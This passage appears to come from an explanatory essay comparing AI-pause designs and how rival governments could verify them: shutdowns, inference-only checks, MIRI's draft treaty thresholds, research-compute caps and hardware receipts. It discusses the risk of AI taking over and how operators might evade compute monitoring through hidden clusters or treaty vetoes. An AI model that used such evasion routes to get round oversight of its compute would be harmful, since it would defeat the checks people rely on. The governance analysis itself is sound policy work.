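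| Cap research's share of compute | The purpose of every job | Everything, with slower research |

All four also require a search for chips that nobody declared.

A shutdown is the easiest kind of pause to check because inspectors don't need to know what a chip is computing. A power meter and a guard at the door can confirm that the chips in a building are off, and they reveal almost nothing about the owner's models or customers. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal less extreme than a shutdown depends on verified accounts of how companies use their compute.

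A shutdown is also the most costly design. Customers lose services they depend on, and companies lose the revenue that pays for the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so shutting down the 50,000-chip cluster would idle about $1.6 billion of chips. Chips typically have a useful life of only a few years, so a one-year shutdown would waste a good part of it. Pressure to end the pause would start on the first day, so this design could be the hardest to sustain even though it is the easiest to check.

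### Running finished models only

A less costly pause would let data centres serve customers with existing models but train nothing new. Checking this is called inference-only verification. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay by someone who spent about a week on the question, describes the main steps, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds the safeguards for the records:

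1. The operator declares which model each server is running, along with the code.
2. Network taps record everything that enters and leaves the servers, and the system commits to the records.
3. Inspectors pick recorded requests at random. On computers cut off from outside networks, they give the declared model the same inputs and check that it produces the same outputs.
4. By re-running requests, they estimate how many chip-hours, or how much memory, all the declared work needed.
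5. They compare this with what the servers could have done in the same period, as in compute accounting.

The recomputed samples show that the answers came from the permitted model, but not what else the chips were doing. A data centre could use the permitted model for every customer and still have spare capacity. Cryptographic proofs have the same limit, and the one in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) doesn't establish "which GPU executed what". Inspectors need the last two steps to find out whether the chips had capacity for other work.

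The essay's writer would want declared work to account for more than 95% of the computation, unless other strict controls were in place. In the 50,000-chip cluster, the remaining 5% is 2,500 chips, which would need almost five years to complete a training run that takes the full cluster 90 days. In the largest known data centre, 5% is 75,000 chips, which could complete the same run in 60 days. Large sites therefore need a much smaller margin of error.

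Recomputation also has a margin of error, because honest reruns don't always match exactly. The same rounding differences complicate replaying training. According to the essay, current prototypes leave about 1% of output traffic unverified.

Inference-only verification has become popular among people who work on verification. Lui's *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (1 December 2026) warns against staking most of the field's technical and political effort on it. Lui does not call the approach useless or recommend going straight to training verification, which is arguably harder but would let some training continue.

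The warning looks sound. A complete ban on training would require governments to give up a lot, and they would soon want exceptions. Scher and colleagues already allow for some, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Every exception requires inspectors to distinguish permitted from forbidden training, and they would have no tools to do this if the field had worked only on inference.

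Training a model and using one are also getting harder to tell apart, which makes the line between them harder to police. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains that developers can run models inside the laboratory as part of a training programme, so some modern training resembles ordinary use.

Using permitted models could also become dangerous. A model that can do AI research could help design its successor without anyone training anything during the pause. Scher and colleagues didn't think the models of August 2025 were obviously capable enough for this to matter much. By November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was warning that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without human involvement. If so, inspectors would have to examine what people used the permitted models for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting new models being created.

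### MIRI's treaty

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI would allow some training under close supervision. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join. It is meant to last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. Its main numbers, which the drafters call best guesses, are:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
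| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training above 10^22 FLOP but within those limits | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it first |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility, after 120 days |
| Listing those clusters | An updated register at least every 90 days |
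| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice and approval |

The first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model used almost seven times as much compute as the upper limit allows. For a supervised run, the developer would have to hand over all the training code, give inspectors access to the data, and use only methods on an approved list.

The limit on cluster size backs up the limit on training. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could break the rule on supervised runs in a week, but couldn't do enough training between two registers to reach the threshold for the outright ban.

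At the same speed, a slightly larger hidden cluster of about 130 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. By the power formula used earlier, it would draw only about 180 kilowatts. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The treaty therefore also relies on sales records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum.

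If one country suspected a hidden site in another, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's Executive Council. But the Council initially consists of the United States and China and has to agree unanimously, so as drafted, either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. This makes the 24-hour deadline much weaker, although a veto would look suspicious and both countries would still have their spies and satellites.

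Future chips could enforce a training limit more directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a security processor that attaches a receipt to each intermediate result, showing how much computation went into it. The next chip adds its own work to the receipt and passes it on. An auditor could then trace a finished model back to its random starting weights and add up the computation used. Splitting a run among several sites wouldn't reset the count, because the receipts would travel with the weights. The system would need detailed tracking to avoid counting the same work twice.

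### A 15% cap on research

A cap on research compute would let companies keep training models and serving customers, but with fewer chips for making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen propose a 15% cap, policed through the verified compute disclosures they designed. They roughly estimate that it would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI.

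The stated assumptions are that the cap begins in January 2027 and stays at 15%. Any such estimate also depends on how fast AI would have advanced without the cap and how much research slows with less compute. Nobody knows either number well. In August the AI Futures Project modelled a related policy that left 5% of compute for capabilities research. It assumed that the policy would begin once AI had fully automated software engineering, and that safety research would unintentionally advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. It took its baseline from forecasts by two of its members. The one-year figure is best read as an informed guess by people who expect very fast progress.

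A cap set as a fixed percentage of compute also loosens as companies buy more chips. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, capabilities work takes 66% of the compute. Cutting that share to 15% would reduce the compute for this work by a factor of 4.4. But if the company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, 15% of it would match the amount used for capabilities work before the cut after about 19 months. If an audit could be wrong by six percentage points, a company using 21% might pass, with 40% more compute for capabilities work than the cap allows.

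The AI Futures Project's rule that companies publish their safety research would avoid some arguments over which research counts as safety research, because a company that used the reserved compute to make its models more capable would pay for all of the research and give its competitors the benefits. The group suggests reserving only 5% at first, in case companies misuse all of it. It admits that companies might keep their best methods out of the published research, making the safety work less useful.

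In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei instead proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This is a shorter version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. He also wants governments to be able to block the training or use of models that present an unacceptable risk.

One version of that second idea would halt development when outside auditors reject a company's argument that its model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver can see the edge. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under commercial pressure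 would probably approve weak ones. A research cap avoids both problems because it applies before anyone has to agree that a model is dangerous, though it also slows harmless work.

### Plan A

Dean and Larsen think a one-year delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty or Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes in a detailed scenario. In Plan A, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. It also deliberately enters "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase is adapted from nuclear deterrence and implies that each side could destroy the other's computing power.

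Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues present *AI 2040* (2026) as a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement, so the agreement has to hold for about a decade beyond that. According to Lui, the plan starts with inference-only verification and adds verified training later. That order makes sense if the first stage gives inspectors time to build and test the tools for the second.

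Public research would make it harder for one country to build a secret lead through better methods, but it would also supply those methods to anyone with hidden chips. MIRI's treaty instead bans the research.

### Progress stored up during a pause

MIRI proposes the ban because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, which is a problem for every long pause. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a job that needs 16 H100s would need less than one after three years.

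Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at the usual rate. A jump like that would give governments little warning that they needed to lower an agreement's limits.

If governments stop large training runs but let research continue, the improvements accumulate. Lifland calls this a software overhang. At the same threefold rate, a company that resumed training after two years could get as much from each chip as it previously got from nine. Capabilities might then rise suddenly, just when governments had decided it was safe to continue. Rivals could also steal the unused methods during the pause.

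Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) estimates that delaying one large pretraining run by six weeks, while research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research, which Amodei has promised to try, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks if companies kept doing it throughout. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. The model's inputs are very uncertain, and the two-month estimate depends on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Still, slowing the research plausibly matters more than postponing one run.

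A ban on research is much harder to enforce than a ban on large training runs, because a few people with ordinary computers can come up with a good idea. MIRI's proposed treaty provides for interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They expect large secret projects to be discovered but concede that small ones might not be.

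Chips can also accumulate during a pause. The treaty would therefore let the Executive Council cap annual chip production, so that a country couldn't build up an enormous stock and then withdraw.

### Making a pause slow to undo

The best protection against a quick exit is a physical change that takes a long time to reverse. If U is the time needed to undo it, a cheat needs U + T days instead of T, and the other side can respond in time if:

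A + R < U + T

The largest data centre can finish the example run in three days, so daily checks and a 14-day response are normally too slow to stop it. If the operator first had to spend 30 days reinstalling equipment, it would need 33 days. Inspectors would notice the work on the first day, and the other government could act by day 15.

The important difference between these changes is how long each takes to reverse. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could replace the fast cables with slow ones and leave the chips serving customers. But an operator with spare cables might reverse that quickly. Removing the chips and storing them elsewhere would take longer to undo. Destroying the chips and closing the factories that make them could force a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding. Scher and colleagues don't think the extra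 warning time is clearly worth the loss of useful AI, and their treaty keeps the chips.

The treaty would gather AI chips in a limited number of sites, where other countries could monitor the chips and disable them if necessary. Private companies could still own the chips. The treaty also lists remote switches that would let the Executive Council turn chips off when it couldn't verify compliance. However, the unanimity rule would let a government block the shutdown of its own chips by voting against it.

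Joint custody could instead require both governments to renew their permission every month for chips to keep running, so a dispute would leave the chips off by default. This lock would physically enforce each instalment of the pause. But either government could shut down the other's data centres for no good reason, so neither is likely to accept such a lock on the computers its hospitals or armed forces use.

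MIRI's treaty has a more modest default that doesn't need a special lock. If inspectors can't tell whether chips are doing forbidden work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. An operator who obstructs the checks therefore loses the use of the hardware even if no one proves a violation.

The treaty also presumes that any unauthorised training run over its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so countries don't have to argue about its purpose. Penalties begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and countries could then disrupt the project by other means. Agreeing on penalties beforehand shortens the response time, but a government would still have to impose them on a powerful rival.

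### How ready the tools are

For now, rival governments could verify a shutdown but probably nothing less drastic. The estimates below differ in quality, and several are one person's judgement.

| Tool | State of development | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and satellites to confirm a shutdown | The probable method for a pause today | David (in Somerville), December 2026 |
| Slower connections between server racks | Feasible with a year's preparation | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, undated |
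| Recomputing sampled outputs | Prototypes exist; probably secure with a year's preparation | The same essay |
| Accounting for the remaining capacity | Probably practical, but without a robust demonstration | The same essay |
| Counting and control built into chips | Two to five years of development, then more time to install | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
| A verified cap on research compute | A detailed proposal, with no trial of its claimed accuracy | Dean and Larsen, November 2026 |

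The essay's writer later became more optimistic and added that some of these tools would probably reach the prototype stage within months. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from Amodo, a group working on verification technology, reports that researchers are developing pilots. They hope to make several claims provable, including that a set of chips is doing only inference. Amodo has an interest in sounding hopeful, and a pilot is far from a system that could withstand a government's efforts to defeat it.

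Researchers have produced cryptographic proofs of inference for models of a useful size, but doing so takes a lot of computing resources. *Seal, Then Sample* (September 2026) tests its method on two small models and in one run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Some stages of that run needed about 387 gigabytes of memory.

The field is also small. A little over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on these tools that the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

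A government regulating its own companies could start sooner, because it can send in auditors and punish people who lie to them. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could, with almost no preparation, require its companies to slow down. Even under its strictest rule, which reserves all compute for outside customers, companies could stockpile data and find ways to run models more efficiently.

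### Are pauses unworkable or harmful?

In the November essay, which Lifland quotes, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland replies that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. That leaves little time for diplomacy. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, whereas the test-ban talks took almost five years to produce a treaty. China may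 also doubt American motives. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reported in September that China had called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic".

A single company faces a similar choice. After the blogger Scott Alexander argued against companies pausing alone, Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a more limited version. One leading company would stop its frontier training and move the staff to safety work and products, then resume training if its competitors didn't follow. Committing in stages like this limits how far the company can fall behind. Irving also disputes that a pledge to pause if others do is easier to obtain than a pause alone, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do.

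The treaty's research controls could also help a government that wanted to spy on its own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse the controls, but argue that an uncontrolled race is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Even if they are right, the powers to follow researchers and inspect their work might outlast the pause.

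Other critics fear that a pause would never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter". On this view, never developing superintelligence is worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Katja Grace, 2026) argues instead that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it, and future generations can decide to resume.

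The investment argument is strongest against a shutdown, which would cut off the industry's revenue, and weaker against a pause that lets companies keep selling access to existing models. Grace is probably right that people would still want the technology, but a treaty might still prevent them from building it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and have agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. People could easily disagree about whether those conditions had been met, and under the treaty's unanimity rule either the United States or China could refuse to relax the limits.
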